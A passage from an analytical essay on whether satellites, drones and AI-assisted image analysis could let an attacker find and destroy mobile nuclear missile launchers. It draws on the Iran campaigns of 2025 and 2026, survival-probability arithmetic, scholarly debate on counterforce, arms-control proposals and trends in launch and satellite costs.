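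Israel quickly gained control of the air, lost no crewed aircraft, and kept armed drones over the relevant parts of Iran throughout the campaign. The drones found and struck many mobile launchers, in some cases shortly before the launchers were due to fire. A drone circling overhead has no revisit gap, and it can carry a weapon as well as a camera, so it can hit a launcher very soon after finding it.

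Satellites helped direct the strikes. Arab News quotes the head of research at Israel's defence ministry as saying that Israel collected more than 12,000 satellite images of Iran for this purpose, or about 1,000 a day. The images were probably most useful against fixed targets such as bases, storage sites and tunnel entrances.

Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. CSIS notes that Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation but only tens in the waves that followed. No public breakdown shows how many launchers agents, drones and fighter jets each accounted for. Agents and smuggled drones probably mattered most at the start, before Israel controlled the air.

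The figure of 120 is hard to reconcile with a later estimate. If 120 launchers were a third of the force, Iran started with 360 and had 240 left. But *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact* reports an estimate of 470 launchers when war resumed eight months later. Either Iran added or repaired about 230 launchers in between, or at least one of the estimates was wrong.

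Israel might also have destroyed more launchers with a narrower campaign. Binnie observed in *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* that Israel at first left some known missile bases alone while striking targets that posed no immediate threat.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 7 April, but *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) counts 181 Iranian missiles and drones fired over the next eight days. Fighting resumed in July.

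Israel's early claims were high. Hvylya's *Israel claims 300 missile launchers destroyed* reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300. Another Israeli figure from March was lower, at 60 per cent of 470 launchers, or about 280, even though it included launchers that Israel had only disabled.

In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, that American intelligence considered about half of Iran's launchers intact. Israeli officials put the share still operational at 20 to 25 per cent. The estimates may be compatible, because Israel doesn't count launchers that bombing has trapped in tunnels and caves, while the American total may include them. If both countries started from 470 launchers, their estimates differ by 117 to 141 launchers.

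Estimates of surviving launchers then rose. In May, *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers. The Washington Post's figure was about 75 per cent, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. If the April estimate already included trapped launchers, digging them out would not explain the increase, so Iran must have repaired or replaced launchers, or the April estimate was too low.

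The Pentagon called CNN's report "completely wrong". The American estimates come from anonymous officials, so outsiders can't check how analysts made them, but several news organisations obtained broadly similar numbers. In public, the Pentagon pointed to the drop in Iranian fire, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said on 19 March that missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 per cent. About two weeks later, American intelligence still counted half the launchers as intact, so the drop in fire was, as in Iraq, a poor measure of how many launchers had been destroyed.

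Tunnels protected many of the launchers. The United States had few bombs that could reach deep underground and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China and North Korea, so it tried to seal many entrances instead of destroying whole sites. By early May, American intelligence judged that Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities and to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Iran also had some success in moving launchers soon after they fired.

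Commercial satellites recorded Iran's repairs. *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (Times of Israel, 2026) describes pictures of a base at Dezful, where strikes in March buried the entrance and Iranian crews were digging out the tunnels a few months later. In October, *Construction Of Iran’s “Eagle 44” Underground Airbase Hasn’t Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) reported new building at an underground airbase that had also been attacked. Such pictures show that a tunnel is open again, but not which launchers have left it or where they have gone.

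There is little public evidence about decoys. Among the targets of June 2025, FPRI lists two fighter aircraft that may have been dummies or unfit to fly. The published estimates of destroyed launchers don't show how many were decoys or ordinary lorries, and finding such mistakes in Iraq required inspectors on the ground.

Estimates of Iran's missiles vary even more than estimates of its launchers. President Trump said in June that Iran had 22 per cent of its arsenal left, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026). In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* gave an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, and reported that even 1,500 was more than half the pre-war stock.

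That would put the pre-war stock below 3,000 missiles, so 22 per cent of it would be fewer than 660. Iran can build about 50 missiles a month, so new production could not have made up the difference by November. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

### What satellites and AI contributed in 2026

The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli satellites photographed Iran more than 50,000 times in about 40 days. That is roughly 1,250 times a day, only a quarter more than in June 2025. The newspaper estimates that the photographs covered more than 100 million square kilometres. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres, so this is equivalent to photographing the whole country 60 times, or once every 16 hours. American satellites added to this coverage, but tracking a launcher that drives off within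 minutes of firing requires something closer to constant observation.

The Space Review's *When the orbital layer is the kill chain* (2026) argues that space systems contributed the most, although AI and drones got the credit. This is plausible for the war as a whole. According to The Soufan Center (2026), the campaign had struck 13,000 targets by early April, and most of them were probably fixed. The argument is less plausible for moving launchers. FPRI's *The UAV Enabled Anti Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) finds that drones were useful for destroying and suppressing both air defences and ballistic missiles.

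AI's contribution to the launcher hunt is harder to judge. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets, but there is no public count of launchers that software found before a person did, or that people would have missed without it.

### Whether the results apply to a nuclear power

| Hunt | Reported result | Found before or after launch | Quality of evidence |
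|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet submarines, 1960s to 1980s | Trailed often, some for entire patrols; share unknown | Before | Good on methods, but no overall numbers |
| Soviet mobile missiles, 1980s | Some probably located by radio; share unknown | Before | Fragmentary |
| Iraq, 1991 | 16 mobile launchers claimed in 43 days, none confirmed | Often after | Good, because inspectors visited Iraq |
| Iran, June 2025 | 120 launchers claimed in 12 days, about a third | Both | Mostly Israeli claims |
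| Iran, 2026 | 25 to 80 per cent destroyed, disabled or trapped after about 40 days, depending on the estimate | Both | Official claims and leaks that conflict |

The campaigns against Iran suggest that a well-prepared attacker with control of the air can destroy many mobile launchers, but not quickly enough for a disarming strike. Iran fired 150 missiles after a surprise attack in 2025 and was still firing after five weeks of bombing in 2026. Some of its launchers revealed their positions by firing. In a disarming strike against a nuclear force, that would be too late, so only launchers found before they fire count towards one. The public estimates don't separate launchers found before firing from those found afterwards.

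Air defences are the main reason to doubt that the results would apply to Russia or China. CSIS points out that aircraft and drones can wait over an area for a launcher to appear only if the attacker controls the air, which the United States could not count on in a war with China. Long and Green are more optimistic and suggest that the RQ-170, a stealthy American drone, might reach western and even central China by avoiding the strongest defences.

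An RQ-170 drone crashed in Iran in 2011, and getting one drone past air defenses is much easier than watching a whole missile force. If China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers dispersed separately, an attacker would need at least 132 drones in the air to follow them all continuously. Without those drones, it would have to rely much more on satellites, which have gaps in their coverage.

Agents can sometimes get around air defences. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia and hit about 40 aircraft. CSIS cites expert estimates that the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. Russia is a nuclear power with extensive air defences, so in that respect it is a closer parallel than Iran. But the operation took 18 months to plan, and the bombers stood in the open on known airfields. A similar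 attack could threaten launchers in their garrisons, but it would be much harder against launchers that had already dispersed.

An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons could also do better than the United States and Israel did, because it would not need the launchers' exact positions. Trapping launchers underground might be enough, since Iran needed weeks or months to clear some of its tunnels and a nuclear attacker could strike the entrances again within hours. These advantages matter most against a small country with weak air defences, such as North Korea. They would not make up for failing to find the launchers in a country as large and well defended as Russia or China.

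## How complete tracking must be to disarm a state

A disarming strike has to succeed against every launcher, and small chances of failure against each one add up across a whole force. An attacker who missed only one mobile launcher in twenty would do better than any hunt with published results, including the recent campaigns against Iran, but would probably still suffer nuclear retaliation.

### Counting the survivors

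Suppose a state has 50 launchers. The attacker has a 95 per cent chance of locating each one in time to destroy it, and success against one launcher has no effect on success against the others. Then:

average number of survivors = 50 × (1 − 0.95) = 2.5

chance that none survives = 0.95^50 ≈ 8 per cent

Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others, and destroys every launcher it locates. The attacker destroys 47 or 48 launchers on average, but at least one survives 92 times in 100. If the chance of locating each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the average number of survivors falls to half a launcher, and the chance that none survives rises to about 61 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker must miss no more than about one launcher in 475 on average.

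The table repeats the calculation for forces of different sizes. China has 132 mobile intercontinental missiles and Russia has 198.

| Launchers | Average survivors at 95% | Chance of none at 95% | Average survivors at 99% | Chance of none at 99% | Chance of none at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 61% | 95% |
| 132 | 6.6 | 0.1% | 1.3 | 27% | 88% |
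| 198 | 9.9 | 0.004% | 2.0 | 14% | 82% |

The first two rows resemble North Korea's current and projected intercontinental missile forces. *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025), published by 38North, a website that specialises in North Korea, reports a US Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that the country had 10 or fewer such missiles in 2025 and would have 50 in 2035. But the article also refers to 17 to 21 launchers that may be complete and at least 27 more that seem to be in production. An attacker who destroyed the ten launchers it expected could therefore miss as many as 11 others.

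The attacker must also destroy the launchers it locates. Suppose it locates each launcher 99 per cent of the time and fires two missiles at it, each of which works 80 per cent of the time. At least one missile works in 96 per cent of cases, so the attacker destroys each launcher about 95 per cent of the time. The chance of destroying all 50 is back to 8 per cent. Firing three missiles at each launcher raises that chance to 40 per cent.

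If the victim also has submarines, the attacker has to find them at the same time. With three at sea and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all three is 86 per cent. If the chance of destroying all the launchers is 61 per cent, the chance of destroying both forces is 52 per cent. Missing a submarine is much worse than missing a launcher, because one submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

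### Errors that launchers share

Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is 95 per cent only because there is a 5 per cent chance that the victim has a cover that defeats every sensor. The attacker then has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 50 launchers, compared with 8 per cent if failures were independent, and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still 2.5.

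In a more realistic, mixed case, the attacker locates ordinary launchers 99 per cent of the time, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the victim has hidden ten of the 50 by a method the attacker doesn't know about. That possibility lowers the chance that none survives only from 61 to 54 per cent, but it triples the average number of survivors, from 0.5 to 1.5. Unless better sensors expose the unknown method, the chance of complete success can't exceed 90 per cent, even if the attacker never misses an ordinary launcher.

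The same applies to a program that misclassifies one type of launcher as a timber lorry, or to a failed relay satellite that delays all the data from one region. An attacker can measure the rate of random misses but has to judge how likely it is that the other side has a hiding method it hasn't discovered.

### Why an attacker can't rehearse

Testing a tracking system thoroughly enough would be very hard. An attacker would need about 300 independent tests in a row without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the system misses fewer than one launcher in 100, and about 1,400 to be equally confident that it misses fewer than one in 475.

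Each test also requires knowing where the launchers really are. An attacker can follow a rival's launchers on exercise, but it has no list of the ones it missed. It can hide its own lorries and search for them, but their crews will use only tricks that the attacker already knows or can think of. The attacker would learn little from such tests about how a rival would behave in its first nuclear crisis.

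Cyberattacks on the networks that carry launch orders raise a similar difficulty. Winter-Levy points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that testing malware on a rival's real network could look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to practise on a model, which could be no more accurate than the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded network.

### Lieber and Press: hiding is getting harder

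In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable. They hold that accurate weapons are making silos less safe and that remote sensing is doing the same to mobile forces. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its nuclear arsenal.

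Their case on silos is the stronger half. They calculate that one warhead from an American submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance in 2017. Accuracy also made it practical to fire several warheads at one silo. A near miss used to throw up a cloud of debris that could wreck any warhead arriving in the next 20 minutes or so. Modern warheads seldom miss, so nearly all failures are missile malfunctions. These leave no cloud over the silo, so a second warhead can still destroy it.

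Lieber and Press analysed a hypothetical American attack on a small North Korean force of mobile launchers. They mapped the country's roads digitally and calculated how much of the network a radar satellite could see from each position. A satellite passing within 1,500 km of either side of the peninsula has a line of sight to 90 per cent of the roads on average. Each satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies shared 20 military and intelligence radar satellites, the time between passes could be as short as 24 minutes.

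North Korea is an unusually favourable case for the attacker because it is small. Lieber and Press assume that a satellite can scan up to twelve squares, each 150 km wide, for moving lorries in a single pass. That is a total of 270,000 square kilometres, more than twice the area of North Korea. China is about 80 times as large as North Korea.

The estimate also measures only which roads a satellite can see, and seeing a road doesn't guarantee finding a launcher on it. If 50 launchers were spread at random along the roads, about five would be out of sight on an average pass. The radar might miss others that were parked or moving too slowly. Lieber and Press say a satellite can tell that a moving vehicle is truck-sized, but the attacker would still have to distinguish launchers from other traffic. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can travel 16 km in 24 minutes. Lieber and Press accept that this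 might be enough time to move between shelters, although the crew would need precise information about the satellites' orbits.

They therefore expect other sensors to fill the gaps. Four large radar drones flying 80 km outside North Korea could watch 54 per cent of its roads continuously. Mountains or distance would hide the rest, which would push the launchers into the north-central part of the country, where stealthy drones and ground sensors could concentrate. This is the most persuasive part of the analysis because it shows how partial coverage can narrow a search even when it finds no launchers.

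In *Article Review 88*, a mostly favourable review, Ludvik (2017) notes that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that their North Korean results don't apply directly to Russia or China. Ludvik also finds their argument about modern submarines partly speculative, because it relies on how vulnerable Soviet submarines were in the Cold War.

North Korea's force is also now larger than the small force in the example. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) reports that it has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. An attacker who destroyed 95 per cent of 200 launchers would leave ten. Their missiles could not reach the United States but could reach its allies and bases in the region.

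### Winter-Levy and Lalwani: deterrence will probably last

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and again in the 2026 interview, that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. They accept that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. But the attacker would have to find launchers, submarines and silos at once, while the victim could respond with cheap measures, such as nets and decoys, that don't require advanced AI.

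They also doubt that a leader would use the capability. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used that advantage to attack it. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to ethical and political limits, including American leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate such an attack.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case is weakest where it relies on the victim to notice the danger and respond in time. Lieber and Press write that the Soviet Union learned in the late 1960s that its submarines were vulnerable, then took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge this history and warn of "windows of vulnerability", periods when one side's technology advances faster than the other can adapt. Anyone can watch satellite launches, so a new fleet gives the victim some notice, but there might be no notice if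 the attacker only improves its software for analysing data it already collects.

Much of the disagreement between the two pairs is about which standard to apply. Lieber and Press ask whether nuclear forces are easier to destroy than they used to be, and for silos and small mobile forces they clearly are. Winter-Levy and Lalwani ask whether a leader could be sure enough of destroying everything to start a nuclear war. For a large country the arithmetic supports them, since even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of Russia's mobile launchers would leave two on average, before counting its submarines. Lieber and Press themselves say that countries with considerable resources can keep their forces survivable.

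### Disarming a state or limiting the damage

The value of an imperfect strike depends on what the attacker expects to happen without it. If the alternative is peace, a strike that leaves even 2.5 launchers is a terrible choice. But a leader who believes the enemy is about to fire all 50 might prefer to face 2.5. Lieber and Press think the temptation to strike would be greatest when an adversary threatens to use nuclear weapons during a conventional war.

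Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics who study deterrence hold that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is little better than destroying none of it, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. The other school, which has long shaped American policy, favours damage limitation, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they can do. Its supporters argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

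Neither calculation shows how much damage a leader would accept. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) reports that optimists often expect even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly, because a small chance of retaliation may be enough. That argument is strongest when the attacker's stakes are modest, and weaker once the attacker believes nuclear war has become unavoidable.

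Missile defence makes partial success more attractive. If interceptors have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, they have a 73 per cent chance of stopping all the warheads in an attack of three, but only a 4 per cent chance in an attack of 30. Defences would therefore help an attacker much more after it had destroyed most of the enemy's force. CSIS notes that advocates of better American defences want future systems to stop about 30 warheads, roughly the most that CSIS expects China to have left after an American strike in the 2030s.

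Small nuclear powers face the greatest danger, but Ludvik points out that the survival of their arsenals has always been doubtful, and that stronger enemies have considered attacking them. No past crisis between a small nuclear power and a much stronger one ended in a disarming strike. Ludvik attributes this partly to alliances, norms and geography, but mainly to the weaker state's ability to retaliate with conventional weapons. North Korea, for example, could do great harm to South Korea without using a nuclear weapon.

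South Korea has been preparing its own conventional missile strikes on North Korea's launchers. *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, 2021) estimates that South Korean aircraft could deliver 86 cruise missiles in a first strike. South Korean lawmakers have suggested that the North may have as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. South Korea also has missiles on land and at sea, but it would probably have to attack every launcher because it could not tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such a strike could reduce the damage from a North Korean attack without coming close to disarming the North.

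### How fear of tracking changes nuclear forces

A state that believes an enemy can track its launchers may take dangerous precautions even if the belief is false.

One precaution is to build more launchers. The number a state needs is:

launchers needed = survivors wanted ÷ share that the attacker misses

A state that wants ten launchers to survive an attack needs 200 if the attacker misses 5 per cent of them, and 1,000 if it misses 1 per cent. Doubling the share that the attacker misses halves the number needed, so better hiding is usually cheaper than building more launchers. But a government that can't be sure its hiding places work may do both, and its rival will see the larger force as a new threat.

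A state can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. This can defeat even a perfect tracking system, because the launchers are empty when the attacker's missiles arrive. But there may be little time to launch. According to Bowers and Hiim, an American general said in 2018 that North Korea could launch a ballistic missile in about 12 minutes. In Li's example, a missile fired from a submarine arrives in 14 minutes. A crew would have only two minutes to spare even if it learned of the attack at once, which is unlikely without warning satellites.

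Launch on warning also means that a false alarm could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Suppose a convincing false alarm reaches a leader once every ten years, and the leader orders a launch in one out of 100 such cases. The chance of accidental nuclear war is then 1 in 1,000 each year, or about 3 per cent over 30 years.

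A government that fears losing its leaders or communications may let others decide when to fire. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the general staff. Goldstein and Salib warn in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that advanced AI could push more states towards such arrangements, including "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. These arrangements make a disarming strike less likely to work but increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

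Dispersing launchers early in a crisis is less drastic, because the missiles stay under their crews' control. But a rival that sees this as preparation for an attack may strike while most launchers are still at their bases. If both sides reason this way, each has a motive to act first.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. A state that feels exposed has more reason to automate decisions for speed. Horowitz adds that people often overrate a technology when it is new and underrate it later. Exaggerated claims about satellite tracking could therefore do harm years before the tracking works. Horowitz acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for any of this so far, because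 states have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems.

Conventional war creates a further danger because the satellites used to fight it can also help target nuclear forces. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), Lieber and Press's summary of their own study, notes that surveillance and precision weapons are the basis of both modern conventional power and a counterforce arsenal. In a war over Taiwan, for example, American forces would have good reason to hunt the conventional missiles that threatened their ships and airfields. Chinese commanders would see satellites and drones searching for launchers, and might not be able to tell whether nuclear launchers were next.

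Missiles that can carry either kind of warhead make such a misreading more likely. Suppose a country has 50 identical launchers, 20 of them with a nuclear role, and an enemy destroys 30 of the 50 at random to stop conventional attacks. On average, the country loses 12 of its 20 nuclear launchers, even though the enemy wasn't trying to attack its nuclear force. Its leaders might then feel pressure to use the remaining eight before losing them too.

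### Why China is building silos

China's new silos look like a strange response to a fear of attack, because satellites can easily find them. CSIS also included the silos in its estimate of an American strike, and concluded that China should expect none of its present ones to survive. Even if China filled its new silo fields with missiles already carrying warheads, only two or three missiles would survive a strike in 2035.

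Silos can still strengthen China's second strike. A missile in a silo can fire quickly on warning, without first moving to a launch site. Silos also use up an attacker's warheads. Firing two at each of China's 343 or so silo launchers would take nearly 700, and the attacker might have to hit them all even if only 100 or so held missiles. CSIS assumes that the United States would have to keep half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, and concludes that an attack on China would use too many of the remaining warheads.

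The first of these benefits requires reliable warning. CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites and judged that, without a more robust system, the silos would add little to China's second strike. Chinese strategists write about how vulnerable their forces are to American weapons, including conventional ones. CSIS therefore sees survivability as a consistent motive for the build-up, but thinks China has chosen a poor way to achieve it.

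Other motives could explain the same silos. Some experts think China wants great-power status, and others think it wants nuclear superiority. More missiles would also help to overwhelm American missile defences, which China has criticised for years. Silos may also have been the fastest way to expand the force. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, cite a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. A state that expected to lose 95 per cent of them in a first strike would have 75 left, so it might want 1,500 only to keep a modest ability to retaliate. But 1,500 warheads would also suit a state that wanted to match its rivals or coerce its neighbours.

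The evidence supports survivability as one motive for China's build-up but doesn't show that satellite tracking caused it. Accurate American warheads threaten silos without any need for tracking. If fear of tracking were the main reason, China's planners would presumably also work hard on warning satellites, decoys and better hiding for mobile launchers. Outsiders could most easily observe progress on warning satellites, but that would fit the other explanations too, since any state with hundreds of silos has reason to want early warning.

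### Proposals for restraint

The most direct remedy would be a treaty that limits tracking satellites. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects AI-driven research to threaten deterrence by the mid-2030s and suggests that two rivals could in principle agree to cap their constellations. But Pimpale sees no reason for the leading state to join a treaty that benefits only its rival. The United States would also give up satellites it wants for finding ships, aircraft and conventional missiles.

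A cap would also be hard to verify. Other states can count satellites, follow their orbits, and use ground receivers to record the pulses of a radar overhead, but these observations would not show how well the operator can turn the echoes into tracks. A software update could make a permitted imaging satellite a better tracker without any visible change. Commercial satellites would make verification even harder, because a government could buy their data in a crisis.

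Rivals might instead agree to leave some forces alone, for example by keeping attack submarines out of a patrol area or by not searching one region for launchers. A promise about attack submarines is difficult to check because they are built to avoid detection. A promise not to search a region is even harder to check, since an analyst can search old pictures of it in secret. Naming the region also reveals where the launchers are, so a rival that broke the promise would have a much smaller area to search. A state that wants to keep some forces untracked is safer hiding them itself than relying on a rival's promise.

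Cuts in nuclear weapons are easier to verify, but they can make a force more vulnerable to tracking. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, reducing a force from 198 launchers to 50 raises the chance that none survives from 14 to 61 per cent. Lieber and Press use this logic to argue against further cuts. They also think restraint in building counterforce weapons would achieve little, because the United States will improve its surveillance for conventional war anyway. Their argument against cuts applies when surveillance and conventional weapons remain unlimited. It is weaker against cuts to the attacker's warheads, especially where the victim relies on silos that each take two warheads to destroy.

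Notifications require less of both sides. A state could announce an exercise in advance so that a rival doesn't mistake it for a wartime dispersal, without revealing where the launchers will go. The rival could check satellite pictures of the garrisons to see whether about the expected number of launchers had left. A state planning an attack could send the same notice, so notifications help mainly when neither side wants war. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters at sea.

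Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons address the risk of a hasty response but not the tracking. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on this principle in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account. It urges the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment. An inspector could confirm that an officer has to press a button, but would find it much harder to establish whether the officer had a real chance to question the computer's advice.

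A state can take some useful steps without reaching an agreement with its rival or verifying what the rival is doing. CSIS suggests that the United States could protect its bombers better and defend its silos with short-range interceptors, which would help its forces survive without shielding its cities from Chinese retaliation. Lalwani recommends that governments check their nuclear networks for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, keep lines of communication open and be careful about describing AI as a race for a wonder weapon.

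## What current trends suggest for the next ten years

Whether governments need such precautions soon depends on how quickly surveillance improves. That depends mainly on launch prices, the price and number of satellites, the time between radar passes, on-board computing, data delays and the accuracy of image analysis. Some of these are improving steadily, but others will run into limits that more spending cannot change, such as how fast seawater absorbs light or how long a missile takes to arrive.

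### Cheaper launches and more satellites

Launch costs have the longest record. Terzi and Nicoli (2026) collected data on more than 4,400 launches for *From Sputnik to Starship* and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. Each doubling of the total payload launched since 1960 cut the cost by about 21 per cent. Their central forecast is $1,600 in 2030 and $300 in 2040, which would give about $590 in 2036 if the cost fell by the same percentage each year. Their most cautious forecast is a 75 per cent fall by 2040.

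Customers have not yet seen much of these savings. *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' investment blog, reports that SpaceX's price for launching a small satellite on a shared rocket rose from $5,000 per kilogram in 2019 to $7,000 in 2026, and will reach $7,500 in 2027. *Space Postman and ATLAS* (2026) gives the same price for 2026. Inflation explains part of the rise. SpaceX also launches about three quarters of the world's payload, so it has little reason to pass on its savings. *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say* (Russell, 2026) reports that competitors want a new pricing model as SpaceX winds down its Falcon 9 rocket. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes a price of $200 or less per kilogram as plausible by the mid-2030s, but only if large constellations keep demand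 high.

Lower launch prices will make little direct difference to tracking. At the 2026 price, launching a 70-kg radar satellite like Umbra's costs $490,000. A price of $590 per kilogram would save about $90 million on 200 of them, which is less than 4 per cent of what the Space Force plans to spend on ground-tracking satellites over five years. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) shows that if launch makes up 20 per cent of a project's total cost, cutting the launch price by 90 per cent reduces the total by 18 per cent. In the Congressional Budget Office's radar designs, launch made up at most 4 per cent of the total cost.

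The indirect effect of lower launch costs per kilogram could be larger. Engineers can replace expensive lightweight parts with heavier, simpler ones. A radar satellite could also carry a bigger antenna and more solar panels, which would let it search more ground.

The number of satellites is rising quickly. Terzi and Nicoli note that more objects reached space in the last five years than in the previous five decades, although most were communications satellites. The NRO launched about 100 satellites a year between 2024 and early 2026. Prices are harder to follow because governments keep many contracts secret. Building and testing costs are also separate from launch costs, as *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) stresses, so one can fall without the other.

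A radar satellite's power needs limit how small it can be. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts sunlight in low orbit at about 1,300 watts per square metre and assumes that solar panels convert 400 of those watts into electricity. At that rate, a radar that draws 4 kilowatts needs 10 square metres of panels in full sun, however cheap the panels become.

### Shorter delays

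According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. The actual interval depends on the latitude and on whose satellites an attacker can use. If the passes were evenly spaced, ten times as many satellites would cut the gap to three minutes. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could reach anywhere in an area of about 13 square kilometres, compared with about 1,260 in half an hour.

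No law of physics prevents the gap in radar coverage from shrinking to zero. Pimpale thinks both the United States and China could have continuous coverage by 2030. It is plausible that they could always have a radar satellite within view of every road by then, but much less plausible that they could watch every road at once.

On-board computing is unlikely to limit surveillance for long. *Orbital Data Centers* gives an example in which each kilowatt of computing requires 40 kg of satellite. At that ratio, a 50-watt processor, enough to run a compact image-searching program, adds about 2 kg. The relay delay can also shrink a great deal, since a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary relay and back.

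The table uses the earlier example of a launcher that drives at 40 km/h while the attacker relays the data, approves a strike and waits for its missile to land.

| Case | Relay | Analysis and approval | Missile flight | Area the launcher could be in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 1,340 sq km |
| Instant relay | none | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 800 sq km |
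| Instant relay, rapid approval | none | 1 minute | 14 minutes | 310 sq km |
| Flight time only | none | none | 14 minutes | 270 sq km |

Faster relays and software can remove up to four fifths of the area a target could reach before a missile arrives, but the rest is due to the missile's flight time. Achieving most of that reduction would also leave people almost no time to check the result.

### Image analysis

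There is no comparable public trend for the accuracy of image analysis, and the Pentagon doesn't publish yearly results for Maven. Recognition networks still do badly in unfamiliar landscapes. More capable AI will probably do better, but only on pictures with enough detail to identify a launcher.

Pimpale is more confident about radar. The retired JSTARS aircraft could tell tanks from trucks, so Pimpale thinks the satellites replacing it almost certainly can too. But a mobile launcher is a truck, so this ability would not distinguish it from ordinary trucks.

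### What happened to earlier forecasts

The United States has twice planned to track vehicles with radar satellites and then given up. Discoverer II, a late-1990s programme, was meant to test two satellites as a step towards a full constellation, at a hoped-for price of about $100 million each. Congress stopped funding it in 2000. The Pentagon cancelled its successor, Space Radar, in 2008, the year after the Congressional Budget Office published its cost estimates. Cost was a major objection both times. The first dedicated satellites are now due in 2028, two decades after the second cancellation, so technical feasibility is a poor guide to when a government will pay for a system.

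*By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a RAND news release, describes workshops with experts on nuclear weapons, AI and national security. In the resulting paper, RAND warned that better sensors could expose submarines and mobile missiles to attack by 2040. It added that a state might want this ability only as a bargaining tool, but its rival could never be sure of that. RAND also said that better analysis of a rival's movements could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

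Eight of those 22 years have passed, and only the first steps of RAND's 2018 warning have come true, though the rest still could. On land, events have moved in the direction RAND expected. The United States has far more reconnaissance satellites than in 2018, and Maven marks possible targets within minutes. At sea, there is still no public evidence that a satellite can find a missile submarine on patrol. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, also worked on RAND's 2026 report about how AI could help the side that is hiding.

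### The argument that AI will make surveillance affordable

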